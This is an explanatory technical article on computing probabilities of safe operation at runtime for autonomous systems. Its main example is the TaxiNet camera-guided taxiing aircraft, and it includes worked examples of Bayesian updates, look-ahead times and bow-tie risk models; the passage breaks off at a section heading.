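# Using probabilities of safe operation to make runtime safety decisions in autonomous systems

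## Runtime safety decisions and what a probability adds to them

An autonomous system is a machine, such as an aircraft, a car, a ship or a satellite, that carries out a task with little or no human control. While it operates, its software must repeatedly decide whether to carry on as planned or do something safer, such as slowing down, stopping, changing course or handing control to a backup. Engineers call the period of operation runtime, as opposed to design and testing, and they call the safer option a mitigation action. Many systems choose by a fixed rule, such as braking when an obstacle comes within a set distance. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have developed another method, in which onboard software computes the probability that the system will stay safe and starts a mitigation action when that probability drops too low.

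### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Several research teams have worked on the same test case, TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes how it works. A camera on the wing, pointed toward the nose, sends images to a neural network, a program whose internal settings come from example data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million settings. A part of a system whose behavior comes from data in this way is called a learning-enabled component. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance from the nose wheel to the runway centerline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional controller,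 with no learning in it, turns the two estimates into steering commands.

The aircraft must not run off the side of the pavement. To prevent this, Asaadi's team used a stricter condition, that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centerline. A precise statement like this about the system is called an assurance property. Whether this property holds depends on the aircraft's true distance from the centerline, and most of the difficulty arises because the software has only estimates of that distance during taxiing.

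Researchers still study this setup. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reduces it to the same two quantities, cross-track position and heading error, for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s.

### Why testing before deployment is not enough

Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that aviation software developers who follow the DO-178C standard must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised, because untested code may contain a function nobody intended. This method fails for a neural network. Engineers cannot trace a given setting among two million to a requirement, and almost every image passes through the same arithmetic, so full code coverage reveals very little about how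 the network will behave on the next image.

Testing in simulation does find faults, as it did in TaxiNet. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran an early version more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centerline and then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway altogether in 9.1%. The runs began up to 8 m off the line and up to 30° off the runway's direction, so these are not failure rates for ordinary taxiing. The network did badly in dim morning light, at a place where another runway crossed and hid the markings, and on clear afternoons when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. When the team repeated the failed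 runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the fault lay in perception rather than steering.

Retraining on more varied images helped a lot. The best version retrained this way met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still mishandled the crossing, so the team had to use training images concentrated on that stretch. Each round of retraining fixes failures that testers have already found. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that design, testing and mathematical verification together still leave a gap, because open environments produce conditions that nobody anticipated. Developers also have no settled process standard to follow yet. *GURU* (2026) lists the joint standard for learned components from the aerospace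 standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development.

### Monitors, backups and the switch between them

The usual response is to keep monitoring the system after deployment. A runtime monitor is software that checks a signal or a property while the system operates. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) reserves the term runtime assurance for a monitor together with whatever it triggers, such as a warning, a recovery or a shutdown. In the basic architecture, a monitor checks a less trusted function, and a switch transfers control to a trusted backup when the monitor detects danger. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, already in use on military aircraft, is an example. It warns the pilot of an imminent impact with the ground and, if the pilot does not react, takes control and flies the aircraft clear.

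The best-known form of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which was not originally designed for learned components. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories to be able to upgrade control software without shutting down, even if the new module contained errors. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the list but not add, delete or alter items, then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct either way.

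A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to establish that it is the right one. Simplex requires only that the command leave the system in a condition that the simple controller can handle. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, derived from the older 747, can keep stable. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to neural networks that controlled a pendulum and a small rover, and the fallback prevented faults that the networks would have caused. Zheng and colleagues describe the effect as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller provides the capability but has authority over the machine only while the monitored conditions hold.

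All of this depends on the monitor and the backup. Brat and Pai require the added safety layer to be simpler than the function it watches and to introduce no hazards of its own, and Cofer leaves open whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. For the taxiing aircraft, the backup is the easier of the two because stopping is usually safe. Monitoring is harder because a monitor can examine the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs, or the state of the aircraft, and these may give conflicting signals. The contingency manager turns the signals into a mitigation action, which on this aircraft is a stop, a lower speed or no change. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports a live test in which the software detected an obscured camera feed and stopped the aircraft until it could safely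 resume.

### The assurance measure

A blocked camera is an easy case. More often the evidence is mixed: the image looks slightly odd, the network's estimate is near the limit, and a moment ago the aircraft was well placed. An assurance measure condenses such evidence into the probability that an assurance property holds, given what the system observes. For the taxiing aircraft it is

$$\Pr(|\text{true cross-track error}| < 2\text{ m} \mid \text{observations}).$$

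The vertical bar means "given", so this is a conditional probability, and it changes as observations arrive. Asaadi and colleagues compute it with a statistical model of the aircraft's motion and the network's errors. In one simulated scenario, the probability was about 95%.

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Take some illustrative numbers. In 20 of every 1,000 moments the aircraft is beyond the 2 m limit. A monitor that checks the camera image raises a flag in 90% of those moments, and also in 5% of the moments when the aircraft is inside the limit. So there are flags in 18 of the 20 bad moments and in 49 of the 980 good ones. Given a flag, the probability that the aircraft is beyond the limit is

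$$\Pr(\text{beyond} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = \frac{18}{67} \approx 27\%.$$

The flag raises the probability from 2% to only 27% because good moments are so much more common than bad ones. A second observation, that the network's estimate exceeds 1.5 m, occurs in 80% of bad moments and 10% of good ones. If those rates are the same with or without a flag, the estimate exceeds 1.5 m in an average of 14.4 of the 18 flagged bad moments and 4.9 of the 49 flagged good ones, so the probability rises to about 75%. But if one shadow across the runway tends to upset both the monitor and the network, the second observation partly repeats the first, and 75% is too high.

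### Three things it is not

Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that an assurance measure is in a sense a runtime monitor, but they draw three distinctions. First, a monitor evaluates a property of the system, whereas the measure expresses confidence in the software's information about that property. Second, the measure combines several sources, which can include a monitor's output, such as the flag above. Third, monitors typically report on the present, while the measure can also cover the next couple of seconds, a span called the look-ahead time. This third difference matters most for the decision, because the aircraft must brake before it crosses the limit. Other groups have reached similar designs. For example, Vanderbilt University researchers estimate risk during operation from the system's state, monitors, fault diagnosis and surroundings.

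A neural network's confidence score is easy to mistake for the probability that its answer is correct. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a taxiing network sorts each image into one of five sideways positions and gives every position a score, with the five scores adding up to one as probabilities would. However, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) that networks are often excessively confident when they are wrong. Nesti and colleagues point out that malicious changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can produce a wrong answer with very high confidence. Checking whether the image resembles the training data helps only partly. Dario and colleagues call such checks a rough proxy for actual errors at best, since a network can be right about an unfamiliar image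 and wrong about a familiar one.

Even a perfectly accurate score would cover only one component's output on one image, whereas the assurance property concerns the aircraft. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, a 2019 forerunner by Asaadi's team, quantified only the error in the network's estimate. That error can be small while the aircraft is in the wrong place, as when the network correctly reports a cross-track error of 3 m.

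An assurance measure can also be confused with confidence in a written safety argument. Developers of safety-critical systems often prepare a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. (An assurance case is the same thing for a wider set of qualities, such as reliability.) Some methods give each claim in the argument a number for how well it is supported. In the framework from *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a claim goes back for review if its confidence score falls below a set value, such as 0.95. Asaadi and colleagues object that earlier methods of this type based their calculations on the structure of the argument and relied on subjective data, which makes them hard to validate. An assurance measure can also be wrong, but it comes from a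 model of the system, so engineers can check it against recorded positions of the aircraft.

### Four outcomes of a decision

However good the probability is, the contingency manager must either start a mitigation action or not. The trigger threshold is the probability at which it starts one, and every decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Mitigation action triggered | No action triggered |
|---|---|---|
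| **Unsafe situation** | Hit | Miss |
| **Safe situation** | False alarm | Correct non-intervention |

A miss may let the aircraft roll onto the grass. A false alarm stops it on a runway unnecessarily, which blocks other traffic, and frequent false alarms make the system useless. Raising the required probability of safety causes more interventions, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. Engineers need a better measure to reduce both at once.

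In simulation, Asaadi and colleagues took a network trained on clear-weather images and tested it under an overcast midday sky. When the aircraft was beyond the 2 m limit, the network's own estimate wrongly placed it inside the limit 99% of the time. Their probability model, with the threshold they had chosen, missed only 1% of these moments, but it classed 20% of the safe moments as unsafe, while the network alone raised no false alarms. The gap between the two methods was largest in this test condition, and it was much smaller for a differently trained network. They count a situation as "positive" when the aircraft is inside the limit, so their "sensitivity" is the share of safe moments that the model recognized as safe. In work on alarms, the word commonly means the share of unsafe moments that are detected.

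### Decisions during a mission and revisions between missions

The idea of computing assurance during operation came from dissatisfaction with safety cases that nobody revisits. Denney, Habli and Pai proposed an alternative in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015) that aimed to manage safety actively throughout a system's life. "Traditionally, a safety case is a static thing," Denney said in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020). He argued that engineers should update it as they learn more about hazards and how well their safeguards work.

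DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work of Asaadi's team through its Assured Autonomy program, for which Boeing built TaxiNet, a shared test case. DARPA was launching the program in 2017, according to Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017). The program's goal, according to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, was continual assurance, in which engineers establish safety provisionally at design time, then monitor and re-evaluate it as the system and its environment change.

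Continual assurance involves updates on two timescales. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, call updates during missions the inner loop and updates between missions the outer loop. In the inner loop, new images change the assurance measure from moment to moment and the contingency manager responds, while the written argument stays the same. In the outer loop, engineers compare how often the aircraft strayed over many missions with how often they had assumed it would, and revise the model, the threshold, the argument or the permission to operate.

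Asaadi and colleagues keep the written argument out of the inner loop because it is mainly meant to convince people, who need a well-defined point at which to review it, whereas a machine can use a new number immediately. Revising the argument can also take more evidence than a runtime decision. A few images can be enough to justify stopping one aircraft, but if engineers had assumed, for example, one excursion in 1,000 missions, they would need records of thousands of missions to learn whether the true rate was twice that.

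## Choosing which probability to compute

The assurance measure for the taxiing aircraft is the probability of being within 2 m of the centerline. The harm to be avoided is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft veers off the side of the pavement or runs past its end, and an aircraft can be more than 2 m from the centerline without this happening. Engineers need to start from the harm and find a related condition that onboard software can evaluate while there is still time to act.

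### From the harm to the property

Asaadi and colleagues (2019) describe two ways to derive an assurance property. Engineers can refine the system's requirements step by step, or they can start from the claims in a written safety argument. Either way, they keep the statements that they can reasonably quantify. The basic requirement here, that the aircraft follows the centerline, is too vague to quantify, so engineers restate it as a limit on the cross-track error. To set the 2 m limit, the researchers' industrial partners asked professional pilots for the exact performance objectives.

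Staying on the pavement is a separate property, whose limit is half the runway's width. It is a safety property because leaving the pavement is itself the harm. The 2 m limit is a reliability property because an aircraft that crosses it has failed to perform as required but may still be in no danger. The software uses the 2 m limit because an aircraft crosses it before leaving the pavement, while there is still room to brake. Simulator tests by Fremont and colleagues suggest that aircraft also cross the 2 m limit more often than they leave the pavement, so engineers have more cases for building and checking a model.

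The price is an extra step in the reasoning. An aircraft cannot leave the side of the runway without first crossing the 2 m limit, so

$$\Pr(\text{excursion}) = \Pr(\text{beyond 2 m}) \times \Pr(\text{excursion} \mid \text{beyond 2 m}).$$

For example, if the chance of crossing the limit were 5% and one crossing in ten ended on the grass, the chance of an excursion would be 0.5%. The fraction of crossings that end on the grass depends on speed, heading and runway width, so the same 5% is more worrying on a narrow runway. The contingency manager that Asaadi's team worked with used a simple model of how a crossing leads to an excursion when choosing its action.

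Some hazards have longer chains of causes. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues worked with NASA rovers that map their surroundings. If a rover misjudges its own position, this can lead to a collision. The team laid out causes and safeguards in a bow-tie diagram and chose what to measure by its effect on the remaining risk. Two safeguards screen out grossly wrong position readings, and the team initially assumed that these safeguards would catch 99% of such readings. The rovers' measures include the number of detected position errors and their recent trend, which help engineers judge whether such assumptions still hold, though they are not probabilities.

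A harm that no property covers will go unnoticed. The 2 m limit, for example, does not cover obstacles on the runway, which need their own property. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated faulty driving commands that caused no collision but made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up the mission's budget. Monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults. A monitor that also checked whether the car could still complete its mission raised the success rate from about 44% to 73%.

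### The aircraft or one of its parts

Engineers can define a property for the whole aircraft or for a component such as the network. An accurate network can be running in an aircraft that is far off the line. Suppose the network's error follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the software has no other information. The network is then equally accurate at every estimate, but the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the line is 99.9% when the estimate is 0.5 m, 58% when it is 1.9 m, and 2% when it is 3 m.

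Component properties are still useful for finding out which part has gone wrong, provided they suit the component. Asaadi and colleagues considered accuracy, precision, stability and robustness for the network. Precision, the spread of repeated measurements of the same thing, had no useful meaning because a trained network with fixed settings always gives the same answer for the same image, even if that answer is wrong.

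The sensors and software also limit which system properties engineers can choose. TaxiNet estimates position only relative to the centerline, so its output alone cannot place the aircraft on an airport map. Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*, match the markings in a camera image to such a map and compute a probability distribution over the aircraft's position. From that distribution, software could compute the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of a centerline, or that it has passed the line where aircraft must wait before entering a runway. In 60 simulated test runs, the median error was 0.07 m sideways but 1.95 m along the direction of travel, so the centerline property would be much easier to evaluate. The probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, differing from observed frequencies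 by 4.5 percentage points on average. But that average is weak evidence of calibration for rare events, and a 2 m deviation would be rare for a system whose typical sideways error is 0.07 m.

### How far ahead to look

An aircraft can be well inside the limit and still be about to cross it. At 5 m/s, with its nose pointing 10° away from the line, it moves sideways at about 0.9 m/s and uses up a 1 m margin in just over a second. This is why the assurance measure needs to be a forecast, and it is one reason to monitor heading as well as distance. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* counts too large a value of either as a failure.

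A forecast can give the probability of being inside a limit at the end of a period or throughout it. An aircraft that drifts outside the limit and returns within two seconds is inside at the end of those two seconds, but was not inside throughout. If the probability of being inside is 98% at each of six future steps (again an illustrative figure), the probability of being inside at all six is between 88% and 98%, depending on how much the cases that fall outside at each step overlap.

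Asaadi and colleagues forecast six steps of 0.33 s, or about 2 s in total. They based this on the time the aircraft would need to leave the side of the runway after crossing the 2 m limit, given the runway's dimensions, the maximum taxiing speed and no acceleration. For a runway of width $w$, a speed $v$ and a heading $\theta$ away from the centerline, that time is

$$t_{\text{edge}} = \frac{w/2 - 2\text{ m}}{v \sin\theta}.$$

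For example, 8 m of pavement beyond the limit and a sideways speed of 4 m/s give 2 s.

The look-ahead time also has to be long enough for the mitigation action to work. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019), which studies passenger cars, requires a planning horizon that covers the longest braking distance, plus any delay before the brakes act. A vehicle moving at speed $v$ with a delay $t_d$ and a deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v t_d + v^2/2a$ to stop.

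Suppose the aircraft in this example moves at 10 m/s and, after a delay of 0.5 s, brakes at 2 m/s² without steering back. It needs 30 m to stop. A warning 2 s before the limit gives it 20 m, and its slanting path covers another 20 m of pavement between the limit and the runway edge, so it exceeds the 2 m limit but stops on the runway. At 15 m/s on the same path, it needs about 64 m and has only 50 m, so it ends up on the grass. A look-ahead time of about 2.9 s would have been needed to keep it on the runway.

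A vehicle can get so close to an obstacle that it will collide whatever it does. The roboticist Fraichard calls this an inevitable collision state. Better information no longer helps at that point, so a forecast is useful only if it triggers an alarm before the vehicle enters that state.

Looking much further ahead also causes problems, because the forecast becomes less certain with every step for which there are no new images. An aircraft in no danger can then have a low computed probability of being safe ten seconds from now. In Tsai and Hariri's driving simulations, systems that looked one or two steps ahead reacted too late, while those that looked further ahead could reject more good commands. A sensible starting point is the shortest look-ahead time that covers the delay and the stopping time at the highest permitted speed.

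### Per event, per operation or per hour

Every probability refers to some amount of operation, called the exposure, such as one encounter with another vehicle, one taxi from start to stop, or one hour. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of exposure can matter. The study simulated a small self-driving car among six crossing cars and compared 15 alarms based on distance and speed with a new alarm based on how hard the car's controller was working to avoid the other cars. In 85 collisions, only the new alarm came in time. Those 85 were 4.25% of all 2,000 test scenarios, but 27.5% of the 309 collisions that braking could still have prevented when the scenario began. With the sensor data delayed by 0.1 s, the share of all scenarios rose to 9.6% and the share of preventable collisions fell to 19.8%, because there were many more collisions.

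Engineers often state risk as a rate per hour, $\lambda$, and need the probability of at least one event in a time $t$. Divide the time into $n$ short intervals, each with a probability $\lambda t/n$ of an event. If the intervals are independent, the probability of no event at all is $(1-\lambda t/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda t}$ as the intervals get shorter. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{at least one event in time } t) = 1 - \exp(-\lambda t).$$

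At an illustrative rate of 0.02 limit crossings per hour of taxiing, $\lambda t$ for a six-minute taxi is 0.002 and the probability of at least one crossing is 0.2%, practically the same as $\lambda t$. Over 100 hours, $\lambda t$ is 2 and the probability is 86%, whereas using $\lambda t$ as the probability would give an impossible 200%.

The formula assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for an aircraft whose network performs worse in dim light or at one runway crossing. If the rate varies in a known way, engineers can integrate it over the period and use the result in place of $\lambda t$.

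Mixing up units is especially easy with runtime forecasts because they cover short periods. A six-minute taxi contains 180 two-second periods. If each carried an independent 1% chance of crossing the limit, the aircraft would complete the taxi without a crossing only 16% of the time. Requiring 99% on each forecast therefore doesn't guarantee 99% per taxi, although most periods should carry far less risk than the requirement allows. Deriving a trigger threshold from a target level of safety requires converting both to the same exposure.

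### The conditions in which the probability applies

A probability that is right on average can be badly wrong in particular conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that the aircraft does a tenth of its taxiing in dim light, and that it is within the limit 99.9% of the time in good light and 95% of the time in dim light. Overall, it is within the limit 99.4% of the time, which implies a 0.6% chance of being beyond it. In dim light the chance is 5%, more than eight times as high.

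A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, which can include weather, light, location and speed. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), researchers increasingly use it as an input for runtime monitoring and fallback decisions rather than as a fixed description.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a way to choose the conditions, using a self-parking car as an example. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and lists the events that lead to it and follow from it. It links each event to measurable conditions, such as rain, fog, lighting and the car's speed, and divides these into ranges, with heavy rain beginning at 0.77 cm per hour. A fault tree then shows which events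 cause the hazard alone and which do so only in combination. The next step converts the tree into a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability of each item depends on the items that point to it. Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulation or operating data can refine them. The network also includes estimates of how well the training data cover the relevant situations, how uncertain the object detector is and how thoroughly developers have tested it. While the car drives, its software enters the current conditions and computes a score.

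The chain from hazard to measurable condition is the most useful part for the taxiing aircraft. Hidden markings or low sun can cause a wrong position estimate, which can lead to an excursion, and the aircraft can check its location and the time of day. The score expresses confidence in the evidence behind the object detector, so it is a component-level measure and not the probability of hitting a pedestrian. The authors demonstrated it in simulation but did not measure its accuracy. They also used simulation data to refine the limits automatically, and some of the resulting rules look odd, such as one in which brighter headlights take the car outside its permitted conditions. Engineers would need to check such rules before relying on them.

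Leaving the permitted conditions is not necessarily dangerous either. Dario and colleagues tested a network that finds runways in images taken during landing, and it was wrong on 20.2% of the images. A check on whether the aircraft was within the specified landing approach rejected about a fifth of all images, but the network had been right on more than three quarters of the rejected images. Engineers have less evidence for any probability they compute outside the permitted conditions, which may justify caution but does not show that the probability of harm is high.

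### A weak proxy and a late warning

A quantity that is easy to measure may not track the harm. Dario's team also tested a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs, which compared four simple properties of each image, such as brightness, with the training data. On the ordinary test images, 21% of its rejections were real errors, hardly better than rejecting images at random, and it missed about four fifths of the errors. It caught every error on images with heavy artificial noise, but only because it rejected every image.

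Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) warned in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, partly because "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, with no obvious point at which the images became unfamiliar. They recommend judging monitors by whether they catch the network's errors. This criterion is still incomplete for a vehicle, because many errors are harmless. Conversely, *EPSM* (2025) notes that perception systems with high accuracy scores can still make the mistakes that lead to severe accidents.

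Measures based on physics can also be weak proxies. Time to collision, a common physics-based measure, is the time until two vehicles meet if neither changes speed. In a simulated lane change in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026), it fell to 1.3 s without a collision, because it covered only the closing motion along the road and the cars were side by side. With a weak proxy, alarms and dangerous situations typically occur largely independently of each other, and changing the trigger threshold cannot fix this.

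If the look-ahead time is shorter than the stopping time, the alarm sounds before nearly every accident but prevents few of them. In the same lane-change simulation, a car that began braking 0.97 s before impact still collided, while one that had about 3.5 s did not. Chahine's team counted a warning as useful only if it came at least 0.1 s before the last moment at which braking could work. In 78 of the 309 preventable collisions, an alarm sounded but came too late to meet that standard, typically 0.05 s after the last chance to brake. A count that ignored timing would have recorded all 78 as hits. Chahine and colleagues attribute the late alarms to conflicts that developed too quickly for either type of alarm, so a longer look-ahead time might not have prevented all of these collisions.

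Replaying the accidents can expose the problem. The team reran the 85 collisions that only their new alarm had caught in time. With full braking from the moment of the alarm, the car avoided 82 of them. The team had not yet tested braking at moments without an alarm, which would show how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing.

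## Computing the probability while the system runs

After engineers choose a property, a limit and a look-ahead time, onboard software must recompute the probability several times a second. It can track where the aircraft probably is and how it is likely to move, or use the hazard analysis to estimate how often something dangerous would get past every safeguard in current conditions. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program supported a full worked example of each method.

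### Tracking the true offset

Asaadi and colleagues track the aircraft with a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the graph of an ordinary Bayesian network at every time step and adds arrows from each step to the next.

The software must estimate the true cross-track error, or offset, which it cannot observe directly. It assigns a probability to each of nine intervals that together span the width of the runway. Seven of them, each just under 0.6 m wide, cover the strip within 2 m of the centerline, and the other two extend from that strip to the edges of the pavement. The software observes the camera image, the neural network's estimates of offset (in six intervals) and heading (in three), and the output of a detector for out-of-distribution inputs.

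One arrow runs from the offset at each step to the offset at the next, because an aircraft cannot jump sideways. Others run from the network's two estimates to the next offset, because the controller uses them to steer. If the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is left of the line, the controller steers right and the true position moves right. Because of these arrows, an error in one component changes a probability about the whole aircraft.

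The numbers behind the arrows form a transition table. It has one row for each of the 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations of true offset, estimated offset and estimated heading, and each row gives the probability of every interval one step later. The team filled in the table from flight-simulator runs, in which the simulator supplies the true offset. They had about 37,000 images, an average of roughly 230 per combination, but an aircraft that follows the line well rarely enters the outer intervals, so some combinations probably had very few examples. Each row started with the same probability for every interval, and a row with no data stays that way.

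The system also uses the current image as evidence. In earlier work, the team used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how large the network's error is likely to be on a given input, but this takes too much computation for images. They replaced it with 280 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an image to place it in a small group of similar training images, and the true offsets in that group give a probability for each interval. The trees learned from different random samples, and their combined answer is more accurate than any single tree's. They also provide an estimate separate from TaxiNet's, although both learned from the same simulated environments and may make the same mistakes.

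At each step, the software computes the assurance measure by adding up the probabilities of the seven inner intervals. Adding only the middle five gives the probability of being within 1.43 m, because 1.43 m is also an interval boundary. The team introduced this second limit when it integrated the measure into the aircraft.

### One update in numbers

A version with three zones, which ignores the difference between left and right, is small enough to work out by hand. Its numbers are all illustrative. Suppose the transition table for the network's latest estimates is as follows.

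| Zone now | Within 1 m next | 1 to 2 m next | Beyond 2 m next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 to 2 m | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Beyond 2 m | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The software starts with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% for the three zones. It first updates them to account for the aircraft's likely movement. The aircraft can be beyond 2 m at the new step either because it drifted out of the middle zone or because it was already outside and stayed there, with a total probability of 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 7.75%. The same calculation gives 68% and 24.25% for the first two zones.

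Then a new image arrives. It gets a weight for each zone, according to how likely such an image is when the aircraft is there. Say the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, because the centerline appears well off to one side. The software multiplies each probability by its weight and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\Pr(\text{zone } i \text{ now}) = \frac{w_i \sum_j T_{ji}\,\Pr(\text{zone } j \text{ before})}{\text{total over all zones}},$$

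where $T_{ji}$ is the table's entry for moving from zone $j$ to zone $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight.

| Zone | Before | After the movement | After the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m | 70% | 68% | 33% |
| 1 to 2 m | 25% | 24% | 48% |
| Beyond 2 m | 5% | 8% | 19% |

The assurance measure has gone from 95% to 92% because of the movement and then to 81% because of the image.

To forecast, the system repeats the movement calculation without an image, because it has no future images. If the same table still applies, the probability of being inside the limit is 78% one step ahead and 76% two steps ahead. Asaadi's team calculates each of its six look-ahead steps this way, starting from the last known estimates.

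### Why an unfamiliar image should flatten the distribution

When the detector flags an image as unlike the training data, the image does not reliably show where the aircraft is. The simplest response is to give it equal weight in every zone, which is the same as ignoring it. In the example, the measure then stays at 92% instead of falling to 81%. If the next three images are also unusable, the measure falls slowly, to 90%, 89% and 87%, as the possible positions spread out.

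Asaadi and colleagues wanted a stronger effect because the movement calculation also uses the network's estimates, which are doubtful too when the input is unfamiliar. Their model therefore assigns equal probability to all nine intervals when the observations differ from the data used to build its tables, so that it doesn't give a confident answer without data to support it.

Seven of the nine intervals lie inside the limit, so a uniform distribution, which represents complete ignorance of the position, gives a 78% probability of being inside the limit and a 22% probability of being beyond it. The team treated the property as violated only when the probability of being beyond the limit reached 30%, so complete ignorance would not have triggered a response. If the engineers had split each outer interval into five, a uniform distribution would have given a 41% probability of being inside. Because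 the probability depends on how the engineers divided the runway, it is safer to let the detector's flag trigger a cautious action directly.

A more familiar tool for this kind of tracking is the Kalman filter, which combines predicted motion with noisy measurements. It is a special case of a dynamic Bayesian network that assumes errors are bell-shaped, centered on zero, and equally spread for every reading. A camera's errors in low sun don't fit any of these assumptions. The version with intervals can represent errors that are lopsided or larger on some images than on others, but it loses detail because it treats an aircraft 1.5 m from the line exactly like one at 1.9 m.

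### Deriving the probability from the hazard analysis

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a system from Vanderbilt University that uses a bow-tie diagram instead of tracking position. Safety engineers commonly draw these diagrams during design. Threats, the events that can start trouble, are on the left. The top event, the point at which control over the hazard has been lost, is in the middle, and the consequences are on the right. Barriers along the paths before the top event are meant to prevent it, and those after it are meant to stop it from causing harm.

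The main example is a simulated self-driving car in a city. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The learned driving controller, which uses cameras, is the barrier against both, since it should slow the car down. The top event is that the car approaches an obstruction too fast. The only remaining barrier is then an automatic emergency brake that uses radar. If that fails too, the consequence is a collision.

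In an ordinary bow-tie, the numbers (if there are any) stay fixed. In ReSonAte they depend on the current state $s$, which consists of the faults present, the environment, such as rain, and the outputs of the runtime monitors. If a threat occurs at a rate $R(\text{threat}\mid s)$ and barrier $i$ works with probability $P(b_i\mid s)$, then

$$R(\text{consequence}\mid s) = R(\text{threat}\mid s)\prod_i \bigl(1-P(b_i\mid s)\bigr).$$

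With several threats, the software calculates how often each would cause the top event, adds up these rates, and then applies the remaining barriers.

In another illustrative example, threats occur three times a minute, the controller handles 90% of them, and the emergency brake handles 95% of the rest. The collision rate is 3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.015 per minute, or about a 1.5% chance of a collision within a minute. Then heavy rain starts and one camera blurs, so the controller handles only 60% of threats and the brake only 80% of the rest. The rate becomes 3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.24 per minute, and the chance of at least one collision within a minute is $1-e^{-0.24}$, or about 21%. Neither barrier has lost more than a third of its effectiveness, but the collision rate is 16 times as high because each barrier now fails four times as often.

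If the software cannot determine the state with certainty, it averages the rates for the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. With an 80% chance that conditions are good and a 20% chance that they are degraded, the average rate is 0.8 × 0.015 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.06 per minute. Most of this comes from the degraded state, even though it is less likely.

In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) applied the method to the taxiing aircraft. Their bow-tie diagram has two threats, a controller malfunction and centerline markings that the camera cannot see. The top event is exceeding the permitted offset, and the consequence is running off the side of the runway. Four barriers come before the top event: runtime monitoring, a switch to another controller, redundancy, and a switch away from the learned perception. A fifth, emergency braking, comes after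 it. For a taxi at dusk on a wet runway, they gave each threat a probability of 5% and calculated an excursion probability of about 1.6 in 100,000. This means the barriers reduce the risk roughly 6,000-fold, which is believable only if they rarely fail together.

### Estimating how well a barrier works

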